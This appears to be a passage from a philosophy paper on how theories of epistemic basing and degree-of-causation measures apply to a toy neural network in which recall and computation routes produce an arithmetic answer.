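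Marshall Swain tried to accommodate Lehrer's verdict within a broadly causal account. For Swain, a belief can be based on a reason that did not cause it if the reason is a *pseudo-overdeterminant*. Roughly, this means that if the actual causes had been absent but the person had still had both the reason and the belief, the reason would have caused the belief.

In version 2, the computing route meets this condition. If recall had failed and the answer had still been right, computation would have caused it. On Swain's account, the answer is therefore based on both routes, even though computation wrote nothing. Turri objects with an example from baseball. Curt Schilling pitches and his team wins, while Pedro Martinez sits in the clubhouse. Martinez would have pitched and won if Schilling had not played, but he made no difference to this victory. If we want to know which route produced an answer,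 the same objection applies to counting the idle computing route.

Swain's condition is broader than "would have caused the belief if the actual cause had failed", because it assumes that the person still holds the belief. The lawyer's case shows the difference if we represent it by a network with a suppressor D, where CW = C and not D, and z = 4R + 4·CW. When R, C and D are all 1, z is 4, all of it from recall. If we ablate recall, the suppressor still blocks the computing route, so z drops to 0 and the answer is wrong. But Swain asks us to suppose that recall is absent *and the answer is still right*. D must then be 0, and the computing route would have produced the answer. The computing route is therefore a basis on Swain's account, although ablating recall would not reveal it.

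Korcz offers a counterexample that is closer to version 2. A doubtful lawyer finds the same argument but dismisses it because the card reading suggests a different explanation for the client's innocence. The cards both cause the belief and keep the argument from having any effect, just as recall in version 2 both produces the answer and suppresses its backup. Without the cards, the doubt would disappear and the argument would cause the belief, so Swain must count the argument as a basis. This verdict is hard to accept because the lawyer has rejected the argument.

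Another counterexample, from Joseph Tolliver, involves a student who measures a pendulum's length and uses it to calculate the period. She knows she could also calculate the length from the period. If she had not measured the length but had still held both beliefs, her belief about the period would have caused her belief about the length. Swain's account therefore implies that her belief about the length is based on her belief about the period, even though she derived the 

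second from the first. In a network, a state derived from the sum could likewise count as a reason for the sum. Bondy and Carter report that most philosophers reject the pseudo-overdetermination condition.

### Beliefs about one's own reasons

The lawyer at least recognizes that the argument is good. *Doxastic* accounts make this recognition central to basing. On the stronger version, believing that something is a good reason for a belief is enough to base the belief on it. On the weaker version, this is necessary but not sufficient.

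Turri gives a counterexample to the stronger version. Martin thinks he has two good reasons to believe in life elsewhere in the universe. The first is that Mars has water below its surface, and the second is that conditions suitable for life are common. Exhausted by months of looking for an academic job, he neglects the first reason and bases his belief only on the second. This may be irrational, but it seems possible, and the stronger version rules it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the case of Ezekiel, a cult member whose leader tells him that his belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes. Ezekiel accepts this, but accepting it does not make his belief in God the basis of his other beliefs.

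The weaker version seems to exclude young children, who hold beliefs for reasons but may lack any concept of evidence. Korcz also describes Wiley, who sees a blur cross a desert road and concludes that it was a roadrunner, because he knows that small blurs there usually are. He has so many mental images of roadrunners that he wrongly thinks he saw one clearly. If someone asked him why he believes it was a roadrunner, he would cite the clear view he thinks he had instead of his real reasons.

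Wiley's mistake matters for language models because the easiest way to find out a model's reason is to ask for it. Suppose that a model produced "85" by recall, but its explanation, when we ask for one, is that it added 7 and 8 and carried the 1. If the model also represents this calculation as a good reason for its answer, then the calculation is a basis for the answer on the stronger doxastic account. That would not show whether the model can add two numbers it has never seen together. Bondy mentions a related account that appeals to what people would say in defence of a belief. Both accounts describe how a model justifies its answers, which may be worth knowing, but neither identifies the process that produced the answer.

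In a later account, Korcz holds that a belief can be based on a reason either through the right kind of cause or through the right kind of belief about the reason. He requires the reason to partly cause the belief about it, which excludes Ezekiel, who relied on his leader's word. But if either route is enough, an answer can still be based on a reason that did not produce it.

### The spilled tea

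Even if a reason for a belief has to be a cause of it, many causes of a belief are not reasons for it. In Alvin Plantinga's example, he suddenly sees Sylvia and believes that he sees her. This rattles him, so he drops his tea, scalds his leg, and believes that his leg hurts. The first belief helped to cause the second, but it isn't his reason for it. Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*. Some causal accounts rule out deviant chains without explaining what makes a chain deviant.

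McCain (2011), in *The interventionist account of causation and the basing relation*, proposes to exclude such chains by admitting only direct causes. He takes his notion of causation from the philosopher James Woodward. A person's belief is based on a set of reasons if three conditions hold:

1. Each reason is a *direct cause* of the belief. This means that some intervention on the reason would change the belief while all the other variables are held fixed at some values.
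2. Each reason is an *actual cause* of the belief. Here, the other variables may take values they did not actually have, provided that these would not have changed the belief while the reason was in place.
3. The reasons are sufficient together. If we set every other direct cause to 0 and keep the reasons at their actual values, the person still has the belief.

Plantinga's belief about Sylvia fails the first condition because, once we hold the scalding of his leg fixed, changing whether he believes that he sees Sylvia does not affect his belief that his leg hurts. McCain's account also excludes a case in which Sally's good reasons make her think about butterflies and this thought makes her believe the conclusion.

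McCain uses the example of a fire to show that a cause can be actual without being direct, or direct without being actual. A short circuit produces a spark, which starts the fire, while an arsonist's device in the same room fails to go off. The short circuit is an actual cause but not a direct one, because it works only through the spark. The device is a direct cause in Woodward's sense, since it could have started the fire without the spark, but it is not an actual cause. Version 2 has the same structure, with R corresponding to the short circuit, RW to the spark and CW to the failed device. Only RW is both a direct and an actual cause, and it is also sufficient, so the answer is based on the recall route's writing and not on its holding the sum.

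That verdict depends on which variables the model contains, as the table shows for version 2.

| Variables besides the answer | What the answer is based on |
|---|---|
| R and C | R, and also C |
| R, C, RW and CW | RW |
| R, C, RW, CW and z | z |

If the causal model includes only R and C, its equations are those of version 1, so the idle computing route counts as a basis. If the model also includes z, the total push, nothing else can affect the answer once z is fixed, so z is the only basis. In any model, a variable can qualify only if no other variable lies between it and the answer. Even an early attention head in a transformer can be a direct cause if the causal model omits the running total of the components' outputs, but not if the model includes that total.

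McCain does not think choosing the variables is a serious difficulty when the believer is a person. The relevant ones are mostly mental states, such as beliefs, perceptions and desires, which can support or undermine the belief. He accepts that a belief can be based on reasons even when the brain processes connecting them are abnormal, as long as the mental states stand in the right relation. Researchers have no comparable list of states for a neural network. They could exclude z because a total push isn't a reason for anything, but they would need a principled way to decide which other components are reasons.

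Directness also means that basing is not transitive. Suppose Sally believes p, infers q from p, and then infers t from q. Her belief in t is based on her belief in q but not on her belief in p. McCain replies that her justification for t still depends on p, because her belief in q is based on p. Similarly, if a network uses a carry to work out a sum and then uses the sum to choose a token, the carry would be part of the basis for the sum but not for the token. A researcher who wants to know whether the network calculated its answer would have to follow the chain back one step at a time.

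The third condition matters most in versions 1 and 3. In version 1, each route is sufficient when the other is 0, so the answer is based on recall, on computation, and on the pair. McCain discusses a case with the same structure, in which Sally has a good reason for a belief but would also have held it through wishful thinking. He concludes that the belief is still based on her reason. In version 3, setting C to 0 leaves a push of only 2, so recall alone fails the condition and only the pair passes.

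This reverses the pattern under Halpern's 2015 definition, where the pair is the cause in version 1 and each route is a separate cause in version 3. Halpern's definition identifies changes that would make the answer wrong, while McCain's third condition identifies reasons that would be enough to keep it right. But McCain adds this third condition only for the kind of basing that justification requires. He defines a general basing relation with just the first two conditions, and under that definition each route in version 3 is a basis.

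### Traits and their manifestation

Turri solves the problem of deviant chains differently. On his account, a reason is among someone's reasons for a belief if and only if its causing the belief *manifests* at least some of the person's cognitive traits. A cognitive trait is a disposition or habit of forming or keeping beliefs in certain circumstances, such as trusting what one sees or reasoning in a particular pattern.

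Turri explains "manifests" with two examples. When a glass falls and breaks, its breaking manifests its fragility. When a carafe falls and someone catches it because they know it is fragile, it stays intact *because* it is fragile, but its staying intact doesn't manifest fragility. In Plantinga's case, one link in the chain manifests a trait, since he is disposed to believe that his leg hurts when it does. But he isn't disposed to infer pain from the sight of Sylvia, so the chain as a whole doesn't manifest a trait.

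Turri tentatively extends the idea to any system with stable features that enable it to produce results of a certain type. If a coffee machine catches fire, and the fire happens to boil the water and produce a perfect pot of coffee, the machine has not made good coffee in the relevant sense. This extension lets us apply the account to a network without deciding whether the network has a mind. It is also close to accounts of when a success can be credited to a competence.

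Turri's account requires more than actual causation. Suppose the recall route holds 85 but affects the answer only by disturbing a component unrelated to arithmetic, which happens to push towards "85" on this prompt. The Halpern–Pearl definition could still count recall as a cause. Under Turri's account, the answer would not be based on recall, because the connection does not manifest a disposition to give the recalled sum. An experimenter could look for such a disposition by patching in the recall route's value from "47 + 39 =". If the route normally passes on the sum it holds, the answer should shift towards 86, but the disturbed component would probably not produce that shift. Whether one answer was based on recall would then depend partly on how the network behaves on other prompts.

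However, we cannot tell from the condition which route was the cause. In version 2, both routes are disposed to supply right sums, and the answer fits both dispositions. Blake-Turner discusses a similar case from Ernest Sosa, in which a fragile vase hits the floor and shatters, but only because a demon zaps it with a ray at the moment of impact. The shattering fits the vase's fragility without manifesting it. Similarly, "85" fits the computing route's disposition, but recall supplied the answer. We need to know that CW was 0 to see this, and a theory of actual causation has to explain why that matters.

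Blake-Turner raises the more general worry that we may have to solve the problem of deviant chains before we can distinguish manifesting a disposition from merely behaving in accordance with it. Turri treats manifestation as a basic notion that we understand from everyday cases. That works well enough for glasses and coffee machines, but the patching experiment shows only that a disposition exists, not that it manifested on the original prompt.

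Ye also argues in *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing* that a deviant chain can be habitual. Joe runs whenever he believes that he is late for class, and when he runs, he believes that he is running. He therefore has a regular disposition to believe that he is running when he believes that he is late, but being late is not his reason for believing that he is running. This objection may be especially serious for trained networks, because training tends to reinforce any chain that regularly reduces error. A strange route to the right answer could become as habitual as a sensible one, and Turri's condition would then not exclude it.

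### What makes a reason effective

Ye thinks the problem with a deviant chain is why it occurs, rather than the path it takes. On this account, a belief is based on a reason if the reason causes the belief, and this causing is itself caused by the person's belief that the reason supports it. Someone who sees Sylvia and then spills tea doesn't think that seeing her supports the belief that their leg hurts, so that belief isn't based on seeing her. The account also allows indirect reasons, which McCain's does not.

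Ye, following Fred Dretske, calls the belief about support a *structuring cause*. When someone clicks a computer mouse, the click is the *triggering cause* of what happens on the screen. Whoever built the computer so that a click has this effect supplied the structuring cause. Similarly, the reason triggers the belief, and the belief about support enables the reason to do so.

None of the four versions of the network has a variable for the belief that a route is reliable, so none meets Ye's condition. We could add one to version 2. Let G be 1 when the network represents its recalled sum as trustworthy, and let RW = R and G. Recall then affects the answer only if G is 1, which looks like the arrangement Ye describes. But G likewise affects the answer only if R is 1, so experiments that only switch R and G on and off cannot show which is the reason and which is the belief about support. Researchers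 would have to find out what each component represents, for example by testing whether G varies with the reliability of recall across many prompts.

The weights could also be the structuring cause, since they are fixed before the prompt arrives and determine what each internal state can affect. But then every working connection in the network would count as a case of basing. Ye rejects a similar idea about people, that taking a reason to support a belief is just being disposed to form the belief given the reason. One argument against it is that if you have evidence that someone has drugged you, it can be unreasonable to keep believing that your evidence supports a conclusion, even if your disposition to draw that conclusion remains reliable.

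Ye also rejects a simpler account, on which the reason and the belief about support cause the new belief together. Suppose someone thinks that the room is hot and that this supports the belief that they are perspiring. The two thoughts excite them, the excitement makes them perspire, and they notice that they are perspiring. Both thoughts helped cause the belief, but it isn't based on the heat of the room. Ye's own account may not avoid this example. If the thought about heat would not have excited them without the thought about support, then the thought about support enabled the thought about heat to cause the belief.

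The accounts also disagree about whether a belief is based on a good reason when the reason causes it through a fault in the brain. Suppose someone's belief that all humans are mortal causes them to believe that they are mortal, but only because of a glitch, and they don't see the connection. Ye calls this deviant. On McCain's account, the belief can still be based on the reason, provided the glitch is a fact about the brain and not another mental state. Turri would presumably agree with Ye, since a random fault doesn't manifest a trait. The same question could arise for a network if a component holding the right sum affected the output through an accidental interaction. The accident would matter to anyone who wants to know whether the model will get other sums right, even if it doesn't prevent the output from being based on the sum.

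### Explanations and successes in language models

Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, argues from experiments that the outputs of language models systematically lack proper basing relations. The experiments mainly used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as a check. At each step, the model read measurements, stated a hypothesis about what was limiting performance, chose a change to make, and received the result. Chacón Sartori scored separately whether the change improved performance and whether the measurements moved as the hypothesis predicted.

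In the first task, the model chose among 12 ways to make small programs run faster. Its changes succeeded 72 percent of the time, but only 41 percent of its hypotheses matched the measurements. In the second task, it chose among 24 changes to an image classifier's training settings. This time 90 percent of its hypotheses matched, but only 60 percent of its changes succeeded. Chacón Sartori concludes that the model's successes in the first task did not come from its explanations, and its correct explanations in the second did not guide its actions.

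This applies basing to actions as well as beliefs. Blake-Turner notes that philosophers have widely assumed that the two kinds are alike, though Kieran Setiya has argued that only action requires a causal connection. Even if basing does apply to actions in the same way, neither result shows that it was absent, because people can act for a reason that is false. In one example from the first task, the model proposed a change to reduce cache misses, which occur when a processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program became about 1 percent faster, but the rate of misses hardly changed. The model may still have chosen the change *because* of its mistaken hypothesis and been lucky that it worked. The superstitious lawyer is likewise right about the client, and nobody doubts that the lawyer's belief is based on the cards.

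The second task has the opposite problem. The model correctly diagnosed that a change of training method had made training unstable, with spikes in the gradients (the signals used to update the network). It responded by limiting the size of the gradients, but the error on held-out data rose from 0.77 to 1.17. An action can be based on a correct diagnosis and still fail, as when a doctor identifies the illness but prescribes a treatment that doesn't work. Limiting the gradients is an obvious response to the model's diagnosis, so this looks more like a failure of that kind than an action unconnected to the diagnosis.

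Chacón Sartori's own definition of basing is more demanding because it requires correct actions that result from correct understanding through a reliable connection. By that standard, any failed action or false explanation counts against basing, but epistemologists treat truth and success as separate from basing. Ye, for example, distinguishes basing from *proper* basing, which also requires a justified belief that the reason supports the conclusion. A detective who trusts good evidence only because of a tea-leaf reading bases his conclusion on the evidence, but not properly.

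The overall rates also give little information about individual steps. If both rates in the first task cover the same steps, a successful change and a matching hypothesis occurred together in somewhere between 13 and 41 percent of them. In the second task, the range is 50 to 60 percent. Even if we knew the exact overlap, we could not tell from it whether the hypothesis caused the choice.

Chacón Sartori also infers that the model's outputs were not based on accumulated evidence, because average success in speeding up programs fell from 33 percent when the model could see five of its past steps to 20 percent when it could see ten. But on one program, success fell from 50 percent to 0, and on another it rose from 0 to 40 percent. If these shifts weren't just noise, the history influenced what the model chose, though often for the worse. That would be evidence that the model's reasons had an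 effect, even if it used them badly.

To test whether the choice was based on the stated hypothesis, an experimenter could replace the hypothesis with a different one, leave the rest of the text unchanged, and let the model choose again. A different choice would show that the hypothesis can influence the action. If the choice stayed the same, the hypothesis might still have caused the original one. The measurements that led to the hypothesis remain in the text and could lead the model to the same choice by another route, much as the computing route takes over when recall fails. The experimenter would therefore also have to block that second route by intervening inside the network, which Chacón Sartori's experiments did not do.

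## Measuring how much each mechanism contributed

A person with several reasons for a belief may hold it mainly for one of them. Similarly, an engineer who knows that recall and computation both helped cause "85" may want to know which contributed more. Several formal measures assign each cause a number or rank. They rest on different ideas of what it means to be more of a cause, and they give conflicting results even for the two-route network.

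### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from an election. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, all eleven voters are causes of the victory under the Halpern–Pearl definition of 2001. If the candidate wins by 6 to 5, the six who voted for the winner are causes too, but each of them seems to matter more than a voter in the landslide. The proposed measure is

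degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other variables that must change before the outcome depends on the candidate cause. Anything that isn't a cause gets 0. In the 6–5 election, every winning vote is already decisive, so k is 0 and the degree is 1. In the 11–0 election, five other people have to switch sides before one vote becomes decisive, so the degree is 1/6.

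In version 3 of the network, where the answer requires both routes, each route has a degree of 1. In version 1, where either route is enough, the answer depends on recall only after one change, turning off the computing route, so recall gets 1/2. Computation gets 1/2 for the same reason. If ten mechanisms were each enough alone, each would get 1/10. Chockler and Halpern suggest using the measure to check how well a system tolerates faults, since the failure of a part with a degree of 1 would change the outcome. The degrees add up to 2 in version 3 and to 11/6 in the 11–0 election, so they are not shares of a whole.

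In version 2, the answer depends on recall once we freeze CW at 0. CW was already 0, so freezing it requires no change, k is 0, and recall has a degree of 1. Computation isn't a cause, so its degree is 0. But this test uses a state that no prompt could produce. Chockler and Halpern consider ruling out such states. In their example of two rock-throwers, Suzy's throw has a degree of 1 if we allow Billy's accurate throw to miss. If we don't, we have to stop Billy from throwing, which counts as one change and lowers her degree to 1/2. The same restriction would lower recall's degree to 1/2 in version 2.

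Halpern later adapted the measure to his 2015 definition. Alechina, Halpern and Logan (2017) use this form in *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* to work out who is responsible when a group's plan fails. The degree is 1/k, where k is now the number of variables in the cause plus the number held fixed in the witness. We choose the cause and witness that make k smallest. In version 1, the cause is the pair of routes and the witness is empty, so k is 2 and each route gets 1/2. In version 3, each route gets 1. In version 2, the cause is R and the witness is CW, so k is 2 and recall gets 1/2, while computation still gets 0.

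Recall therefore has a degree of 1 under the earlier form and 1/2 under the later one, because only the later form counts a variable held at its actual value. A degree of 1/2 is a sensible measure of how replaceable recall was, since there was one spare mechanism. But the whole answer came from recall, so 1/2 doesn't make sense as a measure of recall's share of it.

Both forms are based only on the easiest way to make the outcome depend on the candidate. Suppose that z = 2A + 2B + 4D, that A, B and D are all 1, and that the threshold is still 3. Turning off D and either A or B makes the answer wrong, but turning off A and B does not. Each component gets 1/2, although D is in both pairs that make the answer wrong and contributes twice as much to z as A or B. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) raises this objection with an example of the same structure.

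Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, address the same problem by taking a weighted average over all the causes and their witnesses. They tried several sets of weights on a card game that two partners had failed to win, which had 19 combinations of a cause and a witness. As the weights reflected more detail, such as the number of different moves that would have won, the larger share of responsibility shifted from one partner to the other. The average therefore uses more of the causal structure, but anyone who uses it has to justify the weights.

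Chockler and Halpern also define a *degree of blame* for someone who is unsure of the facts. It is the average degree of responsibility across the possible situations, weighted by their probability. Suppose ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner and only one has live bullets, but nobody knows which. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

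A researcher may be in a similar position, because experiments that only switch R and C on and off cannot distinguish version 1 from version 2. If the researcher considers the two versions equally likely, the expected responsibility under the 2004 form is 3/4 for recall and 1/4 for computation. These figures average over the researcher's uncertainty about which version is correct. Recall's actual responsibility is either 1/2 or 1, depending on the version.

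### The Shapley value

The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture, gives shares that always add up to the total. Let v(S) be 1 if the answer is right when only the components in S are on, and 0 otherwise. We add the components one at a time and note how much v rises when each one joins. A component's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders:

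Shapley value of i = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where n is the number of components and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. With two routes there are only two orders. In version 1, whichever route comes first makes the answer right and the other adds nothing, so each gets (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2. In version 3, the route that comes first adds nothing and the other makes the answer right, so each again gets 1/2. Version 2 gives the same values of v as version 1, because the computing route produces the right answer whenever it comes first. The backup therefore gets half the credit for an answer to which it contributed nothing.

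The formula must give this result because it assigns equal shares to components that are interchangeable in v, and the shares must add up to 1. Measuring v by the total push instead of by whether the answer is right doesn't help much. Each route then gets 4 in version 1 and 2 in version 3, which is still half the total in both. In version 2, the backup gets 2 of the 4.

The same four runs distinguish version 1 from version 3 if we don't reduce them to shares. The quantity v(both) − v(R alone) − v(C alone) + v(neither) is −1 in version 1, where the routes duplicate each other, and +1 in version 3, where they depend on each other. It is also −1 in version 2, so it doesn't distinguish the backup from a duplicate route. For that, we have to apply the Shapley value to what the routes wrote. If the components are RW and CW, and being "on" means having the value from the actual run, then CW is 0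 whether it is on or off, so its Shapley value is 0 and RW's is 1.

Urbaniak and colleagues describe the same mistake in SHAP, which uses Shapley values to divide a prediction among its input features. In their example, a bank checks the credit scores of men and rejects everyone else outright. It rejects Alice, who also has bad credit. SHAP tends to divide responsibility about evenly between her gender and her credit score, although the bank never checked the score. Her bad credit is a backup, since it would have led to a rejection if she had been a man. Their measure ranks gender first, but only when it holds fixed the fact that no credit check failed. When it holds no such witness fixed, it ranks credit above gender.

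The Shapley value does better than responsibility in the example with A, B and D. D makes the answer right unless D is added last, so it gets 2/3, and A and B get 1/6 each. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* notes that the degree of responsibility is meant to be comparable across models, whereas its own measure, based on the Shapley value, compares the participants within one model.

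Both measures depend on how finely we divide the network. Suppose we split the computing route in version 1, which contributes 4, into four heads that contribute 1 each. Recall still contributes 4, but we now have to turn off two heads before the answer depends on it, so its responsibility falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Its Shapley value rises from 1/2 to 3/5.

### Causal strength in bits

Larissa Albantakis and colleagues designed the measure in *What caused what?* for systems of interacting parts, including artificial neural networks. One of their examples is AlphaGo, the network that beat human champions at the board game Go. Even a complete record of its internal states doesn't show what caused a particular move. Their measure of a cause's strength is how much the effect tells us about it:

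strength = log2 [P(cause | effect) / P(cause)].

The probabilities come from setting the inputs to every possible combination of values and weighting each combination equally. The strength is measured in *bits*, where one bit is a doubling of the probability. When the effect involves several variables, the measure also subtracts what the parts of the effect account for separately, but this isn't necessary for a single answer.

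In version 1, three of the four combinations of R and C give a right answer, and R is 1 in two of these three. Learning that the answer is right raises the probability that R is 1 from 1/2 to 2/3, a gain of log2(4/3) = 0.415 bits. The result for C is the same. The pair also scores 0.415 bits, but a minimality rule excludes it because each route alone has the same score. In version 3, only one combination gives a right answer, so the probability of the pair rises from 1/4 to 1, a gain of 2 bits. Each route alone scores only 1 bit, so the pair is the cause.

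These verdicts are the reverse of those under Halpern's 2015 definition. Albantakis and colleagues allow an event only one actual cause, though it may consist of several variables. When candidates tie, as in version 1, they conclude that one of them is the cause but that which one is undetermined. This kind of indeterminacy seems wrong for the question of which route produced the answer, because both routes wrote to the output and each supplied 4 of the total push of 8. Only the single-cause rule creates a choice between them. Albantakis and colleagues do count each route as having the right answer as its effect, so their full account doesn't treat either as idle.

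The measure covers a single step, from one set of variables to the next. In the last step of version 2, from RW and CW to the answer, RW is the cause, with 0.415 bits. CW = 0 isn't a cause, because a right answer makes it less probable. In the step before, R = 1 is the cause of RW = 1, with 1 bit. If we skip RW and CW and go straight from R and C to the answer, version 2 looks like version 1, and the cause is again undetermined. Albantakis and colleagues acknowledge that skipping steps ignores what happened in between.

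They also prove that, for any unit that switches on when at least k of its inputs are on, the actual cause of its being on is always a set of exactly k active inputs. If more than k are active, it is undetermined which set of k is the cause. So if an answer had ten duplicate mechanisms, one of them would be its cause, whereas under the 2015 definition the cause would be all ten together.

The number of bits also depends on what we treat as fixed. If we fix C = 1 in version 1, the answer is right whatever R is, so recall's strength falls to 0. In version 3, fixing C = 1 makes recall the cause, with a strength of 1 bit. Both routes vary in the table below.

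| Measure | Version 1: either suffices | Version 2: backup | Version 3: both needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility, 2004 form | R 1/2, C 1/2 | R 1, C 0 | R 1, C 1 |
| Responsibility, later form | R 1/2, C 1/2 | R 1/2, C 0 | R 1, C 1 |
| Shapley value of R and C | R 1/2, C 1/2 | R 1/2, C 1/2 | R 1/2, C 1/2 |
| Causal strength in the last step | 0.415 bits for R or C, undetermined which | 0.415 bits for RW, none for CW | 2 bits for the pair |

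### Ranking causes by what is normal

In *Graded Causation and Defaults*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2013) rank causes without giving them numbers. They start from the 2005 definition, under which a witness involves a complete alternative state of the model, and order these states from more to less normal. A candidate counts as a cause only if some witness state is at least as normal as what actually happened, and it ranks higher the more normal its best witness is. This matches how people tend to explain events. When flowers die in hot weather because a neighbour failed to water them, people who blame the neighbour usually think the neighbour was supposed to water them.

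Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, a component's inactivity can too easily count as a cause. The approach could help by no longer counting inactivity as a cause when activating the component would be abnormal.

But Halpern and Hitchcock leave open what "normal" means, and it could mean several things for an activation:

- **Frequency.** A normal value is one that the component often takes. This depends on which prompts we count, since a head that handles carries may be inactive on most text and active on most sums. The average value may not be normal in this sense. If a component is 0 on half of all prompts and 1 on the rest, its average of 0.5 never occurs. Each value in a state may also be common although the combination never arises.
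- **Starting state.** Some philosophers treat the state of a system before anything happens to it as its default. Zero is a plausible default for a feature that is usually inactive, but many components have no such resting value.
- **Proper functioning.** A heart or a car engine is supposed to work in a certain way. A trained component might be supposed to do whatever training reinforced, so that a recall route that returned a wrong sum would be malfunctioning.
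- **Rules.** Developers may want a model to calculate sums instead of recalling them. Recall would then be abnormal even if it happened all the time.

The choice affects the verdict. Suppose that a state is more normal the more often it occurs. Suppose also that the recall route holds the right sum on 10 percent of addition prompts and the computing route, independently, on 95 percent. In version 3, the actual state, where both routes hold the sum, occurs on 9.5 percent of prompts. The witness for recall, where only the computing route holds the sum, occurs on 85.5 percent, while the witness for computation, where only the recall route holds it, occurs on 0.5 percent. Recall is therefore a cause and computation isn't, although the answer needed both and each contributed 2. In version 1, neither route is a cause, because the witness for each is the state where neither holds the sum, which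 occurs on 4.5 percent of prompts and is less normal than the actual state.

Halpern and Hitchcock anticipate the objection that this makes causation subjective. They reply that the equations of a causal model are objective once we have chosen suitable variables, but that judgments about actual causes serve practical purposes, such as finding something to correct. People can also give reasons for or against a view of what is normal. This is a good defence of the ranking as a guide to which cause to mention. An engineer who asks why a model got this sum right when it usually fails may want to hear about the unusual success of recall. But in the example, the ranking depends on how rare recall is, and it would stay the same if recall contributed 2.5 and computation 1.5.

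### Whether causation comes in degrees

All these measures assume that it makes sense to call one event more of a cause than another. Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees defend this assumption in *Degrees of Causation* (2009). They build on the NESS test, under which a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set. Roughly, they compare how often each event is necessary to a set that is sufficient for the outcome. In version 1, recall and computation are each necessary to the set containing only itself. In version 3, each is necessary to the set containing both. The two routes therefore contribute equally in both versions, as they do under the Shapley value.

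In a 2018 survey of the debate, Alex Kaiserman distinguishes measures based on dependence from measures based on production. Dependence measures treat causes as things that make a difference to the effect, while production measures treat them as things that are jointly sufficient for it. The two can conflict, as the two-route network shows. Each route is more of a cause in version 3 on a dependence measure, because the answer depended on it there, but more of a cause in version 1 on a production measure, because there it was sufficient alone.

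Carolina Sartorio argues in *More of a Cause?* (2020) that causation only seems to come in degrees. A sceptic can attribute this impression to something else that does come in degrees, as in an example from Halpern. Company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill the fish, both companies are but-for causes, and each has a responsibility of 1. A sceptic can say that the deaths depended on both companies equally, and that A seems like more of a cause because it dumped more pollutant.

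One answer to the sceptic is that each company's share of the pollutant is also its share in causing the deaths, so A's share is 100/160. This is plausible if every kilogram made the water more deadly, but less so if amounts below 120 kilograms had no effect. Then 40 of the 160 kilograms were unnecessary, and nothing determines which company they came from. The answer is more attractive if 80 kilograms would have been enough. In that case, only A is a cause under the 2015 definition, and B has a responsibility of 0. Halpern notes that B would typically count as a contributing cause in law as well, and a share of 60/160 would explain why. He suggests that the degree of blame could also explain it, since someone unsure how much A dumped should give some probability to cases where B's pollutant mattered.

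Huzeyfe Demirtas gives a different reply in *Causation Comes in Degrees* (2022). Everyday thought relies heavily on comparing causes, as when people ask which of two factories contributed more to a river's pollution, and he thinks we should take such comparisons at face value. The sceptic can accept the factory comparison, though, because pollution is a quantity. The hard cases have a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the fish died or whether the model chose "85".

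This dispute matters little for neural networks. Whoever is right, researchers can measure how much each route pushed toward the answer, how many changes would have made the answer depend on that route, and how often the route holds the right sum. The sceptic holds that there is no further fact about how much of a cause each route was. If there is such a fact, someone still has to say which of these quantities measures it, since they can rank the same two routes differently.

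### Direct contributions to a token's score

In a language model, the nearest thing to the amount of pollutant is what each component adds to a token's score. Once the network has divided its running total by the normalisation factor, it only multiplies and adds to get the scores, so we can calculate each component's part separately:

direct contribution of component i to token t = (w_t · o_i) / S.

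Here o_i is the list of numbers that the component adds to the running total, w_t is the list of weights for the token, and S is the normalisation factor from the actual run. The dot means we multiply the two lists number by number and add the results. The contributions and any constant terms add up exactly to the token's score. To explain why the model preferred "85" to "86", we subtract each component's contribution to "86" from its contribution to "85". This removes anything that raises both scores equally.

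Direct contributions have two advantages over the other measures. They come from a single run, so the experimenter doesn't have to choose an "off" value or put the network in an unnatural state. They also identify the active route in version 2, where RW contributes 4 and CW contributes 0. When a weak route and a strong one both push towards the answer, as in z = 2R + 4C, the weak route contributes 2 of the total 6, whereas under the 2015 definition, with each route either on or off, it has no responsibility.

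These shares don't measure whether the answer needed a component. Each route contributes half of the push in version 1 and half in version 3. The shares also don't divide the credit neatly when some components oppose the answer. Suppose that the recall heads contribute 2.5 to the margin of "85" over "86", the computing heads contribute 1.5, and another head contributes −1. The margin is 3, so the shares are 83, 50 and −33 percent. If each component contributes the same whatever the others do, the answer stays the same without the recall heads, when the margin is 0.5, or without the computing heads, when it is 1.5. Removing both groups changes the answer, because the margin falls to −1. Recall therefore contributed more to the margin, but each group has a responsibility of 1/2 for the answer. Changes in the normalisation factor would not affect this result, because dividing by a positive number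 cannot change the margin's sign.

The biggest limitation is that direct contributions cover only the last step. In version 2, R contributes nothing directly, because it acts through RW. In GPT-2 small, the heads that mark "John" as a repeated name influence the answer mainly through the name-mover heads, so most of their influence is counted under those later heads. Similarly, a component that works out the carry in 47 + 38 might contribute nothing directly to "85", while the head that writes the sum gets all the credit. If that head can write either a recalled sum or a calculated one, its direct contribution is the same in both cases. To find out which one it wrote, a researcher has to trace where the head got the sum.

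## When a correct answer is to the credit of a competence

Tracing "85" to one of the two routes does not settle whether the answer shows that the network is good at arithmetic. Twice a day, the position of a stopped clock's hands causes a correct reading, but nobody would credit the clock with keeping time. *Virtue epistemology* builds an account of knowledge on this difference. Its central idea is that people know something when they get it right through their own ability, so that being right is to their credit.

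### Success through ability

The philosopher Ernest Sosa evaluates anything done with an aim in three ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology* illustrates them with an archer. A shot is *accurate* if it hits the target, *adroit* if it manifests the archer's competence, and *apt* if it is accurate because it is adroit. A *competence* is a disposition, based in the performer, that in normal conditions would make success certain or highly likely. If one gust blows a skilful shot off course and another blows it back, the shot is accurate and adroit but not apt. Sosa defines knowledge as apt belief. His scheme also covers unintentional performances such as a heartbeat, so we can apply it to a network without deciding whether the network believes anything.

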